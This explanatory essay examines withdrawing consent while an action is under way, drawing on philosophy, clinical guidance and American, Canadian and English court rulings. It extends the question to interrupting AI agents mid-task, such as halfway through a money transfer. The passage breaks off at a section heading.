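# Withdrawing consent while an action is under way, in medicine, in law and with AI agents

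## What it means to withdraw consent partway through

Consent is permission for someone else to do what would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, a philosophy paper on what people must grasp before they can consent, gives the examples of a patient who lets a dentist pull a tooth and an investor who lets a broker sell her shares. A person withdraws consent by saying or doing something that ends a permission they gave earlier.

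Most withdrawals of consent cause no trouble, as when a patient cancels an appointment days ahead. Problems arise when an action is under way, meaning that it began with permission and is not yet complete when the person objects. Stopping may then do harm, but continuing means treating the person's body or affairs in a way she has just forbidden. Clinicians face this problem with patients who are awake during a procedure, and American courts have dealt with it since at least the 1960s. It also arises with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, using tools that change things in the world, such as programs that edit files or pay bills. The person an agent acts for and takes instructions from is called its principal, a term lawyers already used for anyone who acts through a human agent.

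### How far a permission reaches

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person consents to someone else doing something to her, under a certain description of that act. Her permission covers nothing else. In an example from *The Scope of Consent*, a woman who lets one visitor into her home has not let in a second, nor has she allowed the first to kiss her.

A person can withdraw consent to part of an action and leave the rest in place. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, 2026) describes a user who interrupts a coding agent while it is changing an API, the set of commands through which other programs use a piece of software. The user now wants the agent to keep the existing API and change only the code behind it. In Zhang's scheme, the system revokes the old plan's authority, so that nothing still being prepared under that plan can reach the user, but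 keeps the background material that both plans need.

Kenneth Simons, in *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, quotes the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd's line that consent "turns a trespass into a dinner party; a battery into a handshake". Hurd's *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996) treats revoking consent as a similar power, since giving and revoking consent both alter other people's rights and obligations. Dougherty's *Consent* (2021) describes this kind of consent as releasing others from duties. If that is right, withdrawing consent restores those duties. The image of magic is a little misleading, though, because the change is not always instantaneous. When a host ends a party, her guests do not immediately become trespassers, because they still need time to collect their coats and leave.

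The UK Department of Health's *Reference guide to consent for examination or treatment* (2009) states that consent generally lasts until the person withdraws it, but that clinicians may need to ask again if the patient's condition or the known risks have changed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a substantial intervention on a capable adult becomes impermissible once she expresses a change of mind, even if she had repeatedly agreed to it before, unless third parties would be in severe jeopardy.

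### Refusal, regret and complaint

Withdrawing consent partway through a procedure resembles refusing it at the start, but the consequences can differ. The Department of Health requires clinicians to respect a capable adult's informed refusal of treatment even if she may die as a result, with exceptions under mental health law. If she objects during a procedure, however, the clinician "may be entitled to continue" if stopping would genuinely put her life at risk, until that risk has passed. A patient can therefore refuse an operation and die of her disease, but perhaps cannot require a surgeon to stop while the wound is still open. A plausible reason is that the danger comes from the illness before the operation starts, but from the unfinished work once it is under way. This reason does not fit every case, because a patient who stops a life-saving infusion halfway faces her original illness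 again, which looks much closer to refusing at the start.

Regretting an action after it has finished does not withdraw consent, because no permission remains to withdraw. Someone who dislikes a finished haircut still consented to all of it. Some people who regret an action also have a further complaint. *From pain gaslighting to gender biases in women's accounts of hysteroscopy*, a 2026 study of online forum posts about a procedure in which a clinician passes a camera into the womb, includes a woman who learned afterwards of an alternative that nobody had discussed with her. She thought she would probably have decided differently. Her complaint is about the quality of her original consent, and it would stand whether or not she had ever asked anyone to stop.

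A complaint of pain or doubt that does not ask for a stop is, in practice, the hardest thing to distinguish from withdrawal. The Department of Health warns that an apparent objection may be a cry of pain, and that reassurance may then enable the clinician to continue with the patient's consent. Much of the argument in the Massachusetts Appeals Court case *Zaleskas v. Brigham and Women's Hospital* (2020) depended on this distinction. Donna Zaleskas, who had terminal cancer, went for X-rays of a painful leg in 2011. Her mother and sister, waiting outside the room, heard her pleading. That night the sister wrote that Donna had begged the staff to stop, but when lawyers questioned the two women more than five years later, neither could recall whether Donna had used the word "stop". The lead technologist maintained that Donna had never asked them to stop.

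The family sued for battery, which the LSU Law Center defines as "an intentional, unconsented harmful or offensive touching". Medical battery is touching a patient for treatment without valid consent, even if the treatment might have helped. The judges held that complaints of pain and discomfort are not enough to withdraw consent, but that "stop", or words to that effect, could be. The family also bore the burden of proof, meaning they had to prove what they alleged, as plaintiffs in civil cases typically must, according to Purdue Global Law School. They could therefore have lost the case because one word was not remembered.

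### Three questions

Any objection to an action under way raises three questions: whether it withdraws consent, when the permission ends, and what the person acting must do between that moment and a safe stopping point.

Whether someone has withdrawn consent depends partly on what consent is. Philosophers disagree about whether a state of mind is enough to give consent or whether outward behaviour is needed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that medical consent requires at least some behaviour, which can be as slight as not protesting when a nurse approaches with a syringe. Behaviour also matters for withdrawal for a practical reason, since a clinician cannot respond to a change of mind that the patient keeps to herself.

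The other difficulty is capacity, the ability to make the decision in question. The Department of Health notes that pain, panic and shock can reduce it, but warns clinicians not to use this as an excuse to ignore distress. Public Health Wales' *Consent to Examination or Treatment Policy* (2026) requires staff to act in the best interests of a sedated patient who begins to struggle. At a crucial moment, that may mean pausing, trying to regain the patient's cooperation and completing the procedure, perhaps with more sedation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a contrasting view, that a patient's refusal of an intervention in the body often counts even if the patient could not give valid consent.

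Permission might end when the person speaks, when the other party understands, or when stopping becomes safe. In *Ciarlariello v. Schacter* (1993), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a procedure must stop when the patient withdraws consent, unless stopping would seriously endanger her. Some American courts similarly hold that a withdrawal binds the clinician only if stopping would not endanger the patient. These rules could mean that the original permission continues until the danger passes, or that it ends at once and the need to avert harm justifies whatever the clinician still has to do. On the first reading, a surgeon might claim that the permission covers the rest of the planned operation, while on the second she may take only the steps that make the patient safe.

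After someone withdraws consent, what the other party must still do depends on how much harm stopping at that moment would cause, to the person who objects or to others. This harm changes as the action proceeds. In surgery it is close to nothing before the incision, rises steeply, and falls again as the surgeon closes. A safe stopping point is a state in which one can leave the action unfinished without serious harm, and winding up means taking the limited further steps needed to get there after consent is withdrawn. Medical Protection, which defends doctors in legal disputes, advises them in *Withdrawing consent* to stop "as soon as it is safe to do so" and then to explain, without pressure, the consequences of not going on.

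New consent can justify the steps needed to wind up an action, without appeal to the original permission or to necessity. *What do international ethics guidelines say* collects codes of research ethics, including a rule that researchers must act on a withdrawal immediately. If stopping a therapy abruptly could be hazardous, the clinician must explain the risk and seek consent to continue. If the patient agrees, that consent covers the remaining steps. This is probably the best approach wherever there is time to ask, but it doesn't settle what to do if the patient refuses again.

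### A haircut, an open artery and a transfer

Suppose a customer says "stop" halfway through a haircut. The request is clear, and the permission can end immediately because the barber only has to lift the scissors. The only thing left to do is take off the cape. Stopping leaves the customer with uneven hair, but that was the customer's choice. The barber may offer to even up the other side, but needs new consent to do it, since leaving with uneven hair does the customer no serious harm.

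Suppose that a patient under local anaesthetic says "stop" when the surgeon has just opened an artery. Her withdrawal of consent may be clear, but if the surgeon simply stops, she may bleed to death. The surgeon must close the artery in the quickest safe way and explain what is happening meanwhile. If closing the artery is enough to make her safe, her objection rules out the planned repair. Sometimes completing the repair will be the quickest way to close. But a surgeon who would rather finish has a motive to believe this, which is a reason to get someone else's opinion on whether it was true.

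In the third case, an AI agent is moving its principal's savings from one bank to another. She tells it to stop after it has taken the money out of the first account but before it has paid it into the second. Stopping immediately may leave the money in neither account. Here the agent can reach a safe stopping point either by completing the payment or by returning the money. Her objection counts in favour of returning it, if the first bank will still accept the deposit. But she may not know how far the agent has got, and she might prefer completion if she did. If the money is secure in the meantime, the agent can ask her, whereas the surgeon has perhaps seconds. If a house purchase depends on the payment arriving by noon, waiting for her answer also does harm, some of it to the seller.

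Software cannot always undo an action by rollback, which means restoring an earlier saved state. *MMLA* (2026), a design for AI systems that learn during use, states explicitly that it can restore a declared digital state but cannot automatically undo a transaction that has already happened outside the system. If an agent transferred money and then rolled back only its own records, they would show the money still in the first account while the bank showed it gone. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, note that a saved state is not necessarily a suitable place for an agent to resume after an interruption. Software can also halt at a point where it is not safe to stop, so formal work on agents separates steps that can be reversed, or made good at a cost, from those that cannot.

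*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as the ability of human operators to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, without the agent being able to tamper with the controls. It makes whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs responsible for reversing the agent's effects when necessary. The Consensus also describes some of those actions as irreversible, which makes this responsibility hard to meet. Even if an agent could always be stopped, people would still have to decide whether a half-finished payment should be completed or returned.

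### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A court decides who is liable on the facts before it. Its decision can also become a precedent, which judges generally follow in later cases with similar facts and legal issues. According to Annenberg Classroom, a judge will depart from a precedent if a party shows that the earlier court was wrong or that the earlier case differed significantly. The judges in Zaleskas established that a patient in Massachusetts can sue for battery if a procedure continues after she withdraws consent. They left a jury to decide whether Donna Zaleskas had withdrawn hers, and they did not need to say what the technologists morally owed her.

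Liability also depends on who bears the burden of proof. The patient must prove that consent was absent if its absence is part of the definition of battery, but if consent is a defence, the person who did the touching must prove that the patient consented. Geisinger, in the UC Davis Law Review, argues that consent should be a defence, contrary to the position of many American courts. A patient who clearly withdrew consent may still lose in court because they cannot prove it.

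Statutes apply more widely than rulings, but legislators write them in general terms that courts must still apply to particular events. Professional guidance sets out what a health service or professional body expects of clinicians, so it is some evidence of good practice but not of how often clinicians follow it. Clinical reports and patients' accounts describe events more directly. The hysteroscopy study, for instance, found that women consented on the understanding that they could withdraw their consent. It drew on posts by people who chose to write on a forum, so it can show how a procedure felt to them but not what share of all patients felt the same.

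Philosophical arguments directly address what people owe one another, though their conclusions are only as secure as the premises and judgements about cases that they rely on. Property and agency law have the advantage of long use on permissions that someone revokes partway. But their rules developed around land and money, and we need further argument to extend them to a patient's body or to software that owns nothing and cannot pay damages.

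A researcher can use a formal model to prove how an agent with specified goals and information would respond to an attempt to stop it, but whether any working system meets that specification is an empirical question. Experiments show what particular systems did under conditions the researchers set. Observing agents in ordinary use shows how often people interrupt them and at what stage, usually without a controlled comparison. Developers also replace their models within months, so a finding about how one model responds to an objection may not hold for its successor.

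## Philosophical arguments about why consent can be withdrawn and what remains afterwards

Most philosophers who write about consent assume that people can withdraw it, but few explain why. In *Fickle consent*, Dougherty (2013) imagines that Bethany has told him he may take a short cut across her lawn. She then wrongly concludes that he stole her garden gnome, and withdraws her permission. He must walk round, even though he can prove his innocence and knows she will later say that she wouldn't have minded. But if Bethany had promised to help him move house, she could not free herself from the promise by announcing that she took it back.

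A person who consents sets aside a claim of her own, so nobody else's rights prevent her from taking it up again. A promise, by contrast, gives someone else a claim against the person who makes it, and only the holder of that claim can give it up. This difference can't fully explain why consent can be withdrawn, because people can also set aside claims permanently. Someone who gives away a bicycle, for example, cannot demand it back a week later. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, mentions gifts as a plausible case of irrevocable consent over property, but her own argument covers only consent to what others do to our bodies.

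In *Green Light Ethics* (2022), Hallie Liberto denies that a person who consents waives any right, according to Ichikawa's (2023) review of the book. For example, a host has a right that people enter her home only under her authority. She keeps that right while a guest is inside, and the guest respects it by being there on her invitation. If this is right, a host who ends the invitation is using an authority she never gave up.

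In *Shaping the Normative Landscape* (2012), David Owens argues that promises serve our interest in having authority over what someone else does, while consent serves our interest in controlling whether an act wrongs us. This difference would explain why only consent is revocable. If a promisor could release herself at will, the other person would have no authority over what she does, whereas someone who can withdraw consent keeps control over whether the act wrongs her.

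Dougherty thinks that appeals to autonomy assume, rather than explain, that a present refusal overrides earlier consent. If Alfred agreed last week to have his ear pierced and refuses today, both decisions are his, so he would be governing his own life whichever one we followed. Dougherty instead compares a general rule under which a person's present refusal counts with one under which her first consent binds her. People learn more and revise what they care about over time, so they benefit from being able to change their minds. A binding rule would help them make firm plans, but mistakes under it would be worse. For example, a man who gave his boyfriend permission to enter his home at any time would have no way to keep him out after a bitter break-up.

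Dougherty admits that this comparison is not decisive, and puts more weight on how easily people can tell what they are allowed to do. In his example, Maria invites Daniel home for sex after several drinks, and changes her mind by the time they reach her apartment. If her first consent were binding, whether Daniel may go ahead would depend on what she had said in the bar and whether she had meant it unconditionally. He could ignore her refusal and later claim that he had reasonably misunderstood. If her present refusal counts instead, she settles the question by speaking. The argument is particularly strong for actions under way, because the person who objects is usually there to ask.

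His principle does not cover binding contracts, such as a lease that the landlord cannot cancel. Other considerations override it if they are weighty enough, so Dougherty may cross Bethany's lawn to escape a violent mob even if she objects. The objection must also be "well-formed", meaning that the person makes it in a suitable state of mind.

### Should some consent be binding?

The strongest case for consent that cannot be withdrawn is a person who expects to panic. Sun describes a 2013 video in which a woman named Jessica stands on a cliff, about to swing into a canyon on a rope. She repeatedly tells her boyfriend, Clayton, that she does not want to jump and does not want him to push her. He pushes her and laughs. Jessica said in a later interview that she had told him earlier that day to push her if she couldn't jump, and that she was glad he had. She was calm when she gave that instruction,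 and she gave it because she expected to object. If she cannot make it binding, she loses a way of doing something she wanted to do.

In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg allowed that people's sovereignty over themselves might in principle include the right to sign away even their future liberty. He argued against enforcing such agreements largely because it is hard to know whether someone made them voluntarily.

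Dougherty replies that people who want to bind themselves have other means. Jessica could have promised not to back out and agreed to a penalty if she did. Breaking the promise would then be wrong, but Clayton would still have to respect her refusal. This reply only partly succeeds, since a penalty may have little effect on someone who is terrified. Dougherty adds that revocable consent causes few problems in surgery, because patients who change their minds probably won't turn up for the operation. That may be true of patients who lose their nerve beforehand, but it doesn't address patients who change their minds when they are already on the operating table.

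Sun gives two further replies. The first is that Jessica could learn all about canyon swinging from videos and friends without knowing how she would feel on the edge. She knew enough to consent to a push, but not to one that would go ahead whatever she said later. The second is that consent protects bodily integrity as well as autonomy. A terrified person may be unable to make an autonomous choice, but she still experiences through her body what other people do to her. In Sun's view, nobody has the authority to take away her future self's means of protecting that body.

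Dougherty and Sun disagree about a patient who agrees to surgery without anaesthetic, finds the pain and fear unbearable, and asks the surgeon to stop. Dougherty thinks it plausible that the surgeon may disregard her, because her state of mind makes the objection ill-formed. Sun considers disregarding her a violation. She compares the patient to someone who agrees to sex knowing that she will be afraid, and then becomes too afraid to go through with it. A partner who carried on would be raping her, and her fear would make it worse.

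Sun's comparison convincingly shows that fear does not disqualify an objection. It does not show that the surgeon must stop operating at once, because stopping surgery partway can leave the patient with an open wound, a danger that does not arise when someone stops having sex. Sun accepts that a family may be right to commit a suicidal relative to hospital even while the relative begs them not to. On her view, an objection to what others do to one's body always ends their permission, but it does not always determine what they should do next.

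### Three accounts of the interval after an objection

Suppose a woman buys a ticket for an hour's balloon flight. Twenty minutes after take-off, above a forest, she tells the pilot that she no longer agrees to the flight and wants to get out. The nearest field where he can land safely is ten minutes away, and the planned landing site is forty minutes away. Does he have her permission to carry her for the ten minutes to the field, and if not, what entitles him to do it?

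On the *continuing-wrong account*, the passenger's permission ended when she spoke, and the pilot wrongs her for as long as he keeps her in the air. He may have an excuse, in which case he does wrong but isn't to blame. The problem is that this account leaves him no innocent option, since tipping her out would wrong her far more. If all his options now wrong her, he must have done something wrong earlier, but all he did earlier was take her up with her consent.

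On the *included-terms account*, she agreed to the descent when she agreed to the flight, because every balloon flight includes a descent. Section 892A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential American summary of the law of civil wrongs, contains a rule of this kind. Consent loses its legal effect when it ends, unless it has become irrevocable or its terms include, expressly or by implication, a privilege to continue.

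The passenger's consent can cover an early landing even if she never thought about one. *The Scope of Consent*, the essay with the example of the two visitors, distinguishes what an act of consent permits from what the person had in mind. Dougherty's 2021 book, also called *The Scope of Consent*, argues that the scope depends on certain evidence about how to interpret the consent. A safety briefing that mentioned early landings would presumably be such evidence.

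The pilot may read into the passenger's consent whatever he finds convenient. A 2019 draft for the third version of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Torts* criticises courts for holding that people "constructively" consented to conduct they were actually objecting to. If the defendant should escape liability despite the objection, the draft would have the court name the real reason, such as necessity. Simons, who led the drafting, has since argued for abandoning constructive consent entirely, according to an abstract posted by LexBlog (2026). Section 892A avoids this criticism where the passenger really did accept terms that include a descent. But a pilot who claims that she also accepted the remaining forty minutes is relying on consent she did not give.

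The included-terms account also makes a small part of the passenger's consent irrevocable. Sun rules this out for consent to what others do to our bodies. Dougherty's exception for contracts might allow it, since she bought a ticket, but he also says we especially value flexibility in contracts about a person's own body.

On the *necessity account*, the passenger's permission ends as soon as she withdraws it, and a separate justification takes its place. The pilot may keep her in the air because everything else he could do is much more dangerous. The same reasoning applies to Dougherty's example of fleeing the mob, where Bethany still refuses but the danger outweighs her refusal. The pilot could not rely instead on the legal doctrine that lets people act without consent in an emergency, because the passenger has just refused. According to the American Law Institute, that doctrine applies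 only if the actor has no reason to believe the person would have refused.

### How the accounts differ over the balloon

If the continuing-wrong account is correct, the pilot owes the passenger an apology for wronging her, even if nobody should blame him. If the included-terms account is correct, he owes her no apology for the landing itself, although a considerate pilot would say he was sorry she had been frightened.

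The necessity account allows for a middle position. Sun, drawing on Bernard Williams, argues that an act can be right overall and still leave a moral remainder, a fault towards someone that calls for a response. Someone who lies to their spouse to protect a friend may have done the right thing and still have reason to apologise. Similarly, the pilot could say "I'm sorry I had to keep you up here" and be expressing more than sympathy. However, Sun doesn't separate the necessity account from the continuing-wrong account very clearly. She says that the family in her hospital case "wrongfully infringed" their relative's bodily integrity and also that they did the right thing.

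In a well-known example of Feinberg's, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to keep warm. He is justified, but he should pay the owner for what he used. If necessity justifies the pilot, perhaps he should also compensate the passenger for what he does to her without her permission. But the hiker saved himself by using someone else's property, whereas the pilot is bringing the passenger down safely along with himself, so her claim is weaker unless the landing injures her. On the continuing-wrong account, she has a claim for all ten minutes, because an excuse removes blame but not necessarily the duty to make amends. On the included-terms account, she has no claim unless the pilot lands carelessly or takes longer than she agreed to, and she probably still owes the full fare.

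The accounts also differ on who decides how long winding up lasts. On the included-terms account, the pilot may choose the field, within reason, if the passenger agreed to a descent at his discretion. If he is relying on necessity, he still has to decide in the air, but other people can check the decision afterwards, for example by asking whether he passed a nearer safe field. For privileges such as self-defence, the American Law Institute requires both necessity and proportionality, and a pilot who keeps an unwilling passenger in the air should arguably meet similar conditions. On the continuing-wrong account, he has no discretion to prolong the flight, because he wrongs her more with each extra minute.

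Suppose the passenger says "land now, even if it hurts me". On all three accounts, the pilot may refuse to crash into the trees, because she cannot accept that risk on his behalf. Now suppose she is alone in a balloon on a cable, so that only she is at risk. An operator on the ground can winch her down gently in ten minutes, or in one minute with a serious risk of breaking her ankle. On the included-terms account, she agreed to an ordinary descent, so the operator may continue with it. On the continuing-wrong account, he should probably use the fast winch, because it shortens the wrong and she has accepted the risk. The necessity account seems to lead to the same answer, because the slow descent protects only her and a competent adult can usually decline protection.

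But in saying this she is both withdrawing consent to the flight and consenting to a risk of injury. Sun argues that the standard for revoking consent should be low and the standard for giving it high, because leaving someone's body alone is seldom as serious a wrong as interfering with it without valid consent. By that test, a panicking passenger can withdraw from the flight but perhaps cannot validly agree to risk a broken ankle. The operator could then refuse to descend at the dangerous speed and still respect her withdrawal, provided that he brings her down as fast as he safely can.

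The necessity account seems to explain the balloon case best, because it shows why the pilot may take ten minutes to land but not forty, and why it matters whether anyone else is in the basket. The included-terms account is still useful when the passenger accepted particular steps in advance, for example if the pilot told her before take-off that an early landing could take fifteen minutes.

### When stopping harms someone else

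Judith Jarvis Thomson's *A Defense of Abortion* (1971) contains the best-known case of someone who needs another person's body to survive. You wake up connected to a famous violinist with a fatal kidney disease. A society of music lovers has kidnapped you because only you have the right blood type, and has plugged his circulation into yours. He will die if you unplug yourself now, but he will recover if you stay connected for nine months. Thomson argues that you may unplug yourself, because a right to life does not include a right to use someone else's body. She adds that if he needed your kidneys for only an hour, you ought to let him use them, though he would still have no right to them.

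In the original case you never agreed to any of this, so you have no consent to withdraw. Some replies change that. Mary Anne Warren, who defended abortion on other grounds, imagined in *On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion* (1973) that you had joined the society voluntarily, knowing that its members draw lots to decide who will save a sick violinist. She thought this gave at least some reason to believe you must stay. David Boonin, in his own book called *A Defense of Abortion* (2003), answers such arguments by distinguishing between risking an outcome and agreeing to it. A person can do something voluntarily, knowing that someone may come to depend on her as a result, without having agreed to support that person.

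Boonin's distinction does not help someone who agreed to the support itself. Suppose you volunteered for all nine months and want to stop after four. On Dougherty's view, your consent to the use of your kidneys ends when you withdraw it. If you also promised to stay, the violinist can complain that you broke your word, but that does not entitle the doctors to hold you down. Sun reports a related view of Liberto's, that a promise to have sex binds the person who makes it, but the person who receives it has a duty to release her.

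The violinist has a stronger complaint if he lost another chance of rescue because of your offer. Perhaps a second volunteer went home because you had agreed, and nobody can now find her. Stopping would then leave him worse off than if you had never come forward, as can happen when a marrow donor withdraws late. This looks more like harming him than declining to rescue him. You may therefore have a duty to stay for a while or to help find a replacement, but it is much less clear that anyone may force you to.

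Thomson's case also shows that the necessity account needs a limit on what one person must bear for another's benefit. If saving a life always justified going on without consent, the doctors could keep you connected for the remaining five months. Keeping you connected for an hour while they set up a machine for the violinist is much easier to defend, and resembles the ten minutes in the balloon. The included-terms account needs a limit too. You agreed to nine months, and if "winding up" could cover all of that time, you would have no power to withdraw.

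### What these arguments leave open

Some of the cases divide philosophers. Dougherty discusses Andy Egan's variation on the story of Odysseus, who has himself tied to his ship's mast so that he can hear the Sirens without going to them. In Egan's version, Odysseus calmly and rationally changes his mind when he hears the song, rather than going mad, and asks his crew to untie him. Dougherty thinks that they are effectively kidnapping him if they refuse, but when he put the case to a conference audience of philosophers, they voted 27 to 10 that the crew could keep Odysseus tied up. The vote suggests that neither answer is obvious enough to build a theory on, though it doesn't establish who is right.

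Dougherty's own argument also rests partly on predictions. He concedes it is hard to know by reflection alone how people would behave if consent were binding. They might become much more careful about adding conditions to it.

These arguments also do not establish how clear an objection must be. Alexander, Hurd and Westen argue in *Consent Does Not Require Communication* that consent is an attitude, which can change what others are permitted to do even if the person never expresses it. If withdrawal works the same way, a balloon passenger who silently changes her mind has already withdrawn her consent, and the pilot is carrying her without permission. Dougherty holds that consent is behaviour that expresses the person's will, so presumably the passenger has not withdrawn hers until she says or does something. Alan Wertheimer's *Consent to Sexual Relations* (2003) also treats consent as communication.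 Both sides can agree that nobody should blame a pilot who had no way of knowing that she had changed her mind.

They could also agree on all of this and still not know what the pilot should do if the passenger grips the basket and says "I really don't like this". Sun's low standard for revoking consent suggests that he should at least ask whether she wants to land. If she is too frightened to answer, he must decide how to interpret her, which depends on how often passengers who say such things really want to come down and how risky an unplanned landing would be. Philosophers can identify these questions, but the pilot needs experience of passengers and landings to answer them.

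## Court rulings on patients who say stop

On 19 August 1959 a woman in Georgia went to Dr Boland, her doctor for years, for a bowel examination with barium, a chalky liquid that shows up on X-rays. She had arranged the appointment herself. She expected to drink the barium, as she had on earlier visits, but a technician named Woolley gave it to her as an enema through her colostomy, a surgical opening from the bowel to the surface of the abdomen.

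She later testified that she had asked Woolley to let her insert the tube, because she knew how to get it round a bend without pain, and that she had tried to take it out of his hand. He refused and pushed it in himself. When the barium began to flow, she told him that she had only a small part of her large colon left and could not take it all. She said "It's just killing me", and kept begging Woolley and a Dr Pilcher not to give her any more. She was shaking so badly that they held her on the table. She sued Boland and Woolley for battery and lost, and the Georgia Court of Appeals upheld that result in *Mims v. Boland* (1964).

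They had looked for an earlier decision on whether a patient can withdraw consent once an examination has begun, and had found none in Georgia or anywhere else. Patients had very probably objected before. But a patient whose doctor stops has nothing to sue over, and many whose doctors carry on will lack the money, the evidence or an injury serious enough to justify a lawsuit. We therefore can't use reported cases to estimate how often patients object during procedures, or how often clinicians heed them. Even Mims, which became the leading American decision, is cited by only 38 later cases in one legal database.

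### The test in Mims

The Georgia judges accepted that a patient can withdraw consent partway through, but they worried about what would happen if a doctor stopped "in midstream". The patient might die or be harmed, and the doctor might then face a malpractice suit, a criminal charge or condemnation by the profession. So they required a patient who sues for battery to prove two things.

1. She withdrew consent unmistakably. Her words or actions must be open to no other inference, must come from "a clear and rational mind", and must leave reasonable people in no doubt.
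2. Stopping was medically feasible. The doctor could have broken off at that point without harm to her health or life, and only medical evidence can prove this.

The second requirement is that stopping must be feasible. The judges made the patient prove both requirements because they thought a more lenient rule would expose doctors to endless harassment whenever a treatment was not a complete success.

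Mims failed on both counts. In the judges' view, she had only protested about pain and disagreed with how the staff were giving the barium. No doctor had testified that it would have been feasible to stop the enema at any stage.

The judges' reading of her words is hard to accept. Someone who begs not to be given any more of something is ordinarily asking the other person to stop. The judges may have thought she still wanted the examination and objected only to Woolley's technique, since she had begun by offering to insert the tube herself. That would explain the struggle over the tube, but not the begging afterwards.

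The test is also unclear about when the permission ends. The judges made feasibility part of what counts as an effective withdrawal "as a matter of law". Under that wording, a patient who objects at a dangerous moment has not legally withdrawn consent, and the doctor still has the original permission. This resembles the included-terms account of the balloon flight. The Massachusetts Appeals Court, adapting the test in 2020, wrote instead that continued treatment may be battery if the patient has withdrawn consent and it is feasible to stop. That is closer to the necessity account, because the patient's permission can end while the danger still excuses the doctor from liability. Either wording gives the same outcome, which may be why judges have not needed to choose between them.

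### When a complaint becomes a withdrawal

In 1992 Shirley Coulter went to a surgical centre in Louisville, Kentucky, to have a growth removed from her lower eyelid. A nurse put an automatic blood pressure cuff on her arm. Coulter testified that the first inflation caused her extreme pain and that she said "Take it off. I can't stand it." According to her, the cuff inflated again almost immediately, she cried out again, and the staff removed it only after several more minutes and another inflation. They then finished the operation without it. A surgeon who later operated on her arm found bleeding around a nerve.

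The eye surgeon, Dr Thomas, remembered Coulter complaining only that the cuff was tight. He and the nurse testified that patients often say this. Coulter had also complained that the room and the heart-monitor pads were cold and that the anaesthetic injection was uncomfortable, and she believed that the staff had dismissed her as a "complainer".

The trial judge let the jury consider negligence but not battery, and the jury found for the defendants. In *Coulter v. Thomas* (2000), the Kentucky Supreme Court adopted the Mims test and sent the battery claim back for trial. If jurors believed Coulter, "take it off" could be clear enough to withdraw consent. The judges thought Mims, by contrast, had never plainly asked anyone to take the tube out. Two justices dissented because they did not think even Coulter's own version of her words was enough.

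Coulter objected only to the cuff and never asked Thomas to stop operating on her eyelid. The majority readily accepted that she could withdraw consent to one part of a procedure while still consenting to the rest. If the Georgia judges had taken the same approach, they might have asked whether Mims had withdrawn consent to more barium, even if she still wanted the pictures.

The staff's testimony that complaints are common explains why they left the cuff on, but it is weak evidence of what Coulter meant. If nine in ten patients who call a cuff tight are content to keep it on, a nurse may reasonably assume that the next one is too. That assumption no longer holds when a patient says "take it off", however much she has complained about the cold.

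The Massachusetts judges made a similar distinction in the case of Donna Zaleskas, the cancer patient whose family heard her pleading during X-rays. They relied partly on *Yoder v. Cotton*, a 2008 Nebraska decision against a patient who had complained of discomfort during an examination but had not clearly asked for it to stop. They also cited a federal case from Alabama in which a woman had screamed at a medical worker to stop inserting an intravenous line. Her battery claim depended on whether this had revoked her consent.

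Neither Donna's mother nor her sister could remember hearing the word "stop", so the Massachusetts judges looked for other evidence. The hospital's own record of the family's complaint, made the day after the X-rays, included the words "please stop". The lead technologist had promised the family that he would stop if the pain became too much. He later told them that he had stopped early, after five of the six images, but the record indicated that his team had taken all six. The judges thought a jury could infer that Donna had asked to stop and that he had invented the early finish to reassure relatives who might have heard her. They were deciding only whether the case could go to trial, so they had to read the evidence in the family's favour.

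All these courts set a high standard for withdrawing consent, whereas Sun argued for a low one. The courts have a reason that Sun does not, because they are deciding whether someone should pay damages for battery, and it seems harsh to impose them on a clinician who honestly mistook a request to stop for a cry of pain. But this does not justify carrying on without checking, since the clinician can usually find out what the patient wants by asking, "Do you want me to stop?" Under the Georgia test and its successors, she is no worse off if she doesn't ask. She may even be in a stronger legal position if she hears "that's all I can take" and says nothing than if she asks and gets a clear answer.

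### Sedation and the "clear and rational mind"

Patients who object during a procedure are often frightened, in pain or drugged, so the requirement of a clear mind could exclude many of them. An English judge relied on a similar point in 2015. *Connolly v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust*, a case summary by the barristers' chambers 39 Essex Chambers, describes a 52-year-old woman who went into hospital for an angiogram. In this procedure, doctors pass a thin tube into an artery and inject dye to make the blood vessels visible on X-ray. The tube caused a spasm and pain in her right arm. The team gave her painkillers, tried again, and eventually went in through the groin. Early in the procedure they found a life-threatening blockage in an artery, so they went on to an angioplasty, which opens the vessel. During the procedure, one of the main arteries of her heart tore.

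Mrs Connolly claimed she had withdrawn her consent before the doctors went in through her groin, and that the tear came later. The judge decided the tear had come first. He also found that she had not shown she withdrew consent, and that sedation and painkillers had left her without the capacity to do so. In any case, he thought it reasonable to continue once the emergency arose, because she would have died if the staff had stopped.

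The point about the emergency is convincing. The finding about sedation is more troubling, even though it concerned one patient and the particular drugs she had taken. Clinicians give sedatives for many procedures in which the patient stays awake. If a usual dose removes the capacity to withdraw consent, the clinician takes away the patient's power to say stop shortly after the procedure begins, even though she has been told she can say it at any time. A hospital that relies on this argument should at least have to explain why its staff told her she could stop them.

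In 2016 judges on the Pacific island of Guam, a US territory, left the requirement of a clear mind out of their version of the test. Steven Levin had signed consent forms for a cataract operation at the US Naval Hospital there. He claimed that seeing the surgical equipment made him withdraw his consent, and that he withdrew it again after the anaesthetic. The surgeon went ahead, and afterwards Levin's cornea became cloudy.

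Levin sued the federal government and spent years establishing his right to do so. The trial court dismissed his battery claim because it read federal law as barring such claims over operations by military doctors. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2013. *Levin v. United States* established that a patient may sue the government for this kind of battery, but it did not decide what a patient must say to withdraw consent. The trial court then asked Guam's judges whether the island followed Mims.

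The Supreme Court of Guam said in *Levin v. United States* (2016) that it followed the principles of the earlier test, but it used wording from the Nebraska case. The patient must have used language that unequivocally revoked consent and had no other reasonable interpretation, and stopping must have been medically feasible. The court gave no reason for leaving out the requirement of a clear mind, and may not have meant to change the test. The government's lawyers tried to raise Levin's mental condition, but the court refused to consider it because it was not among the facts the trial court had sent.

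### Proving that stopping was feasible

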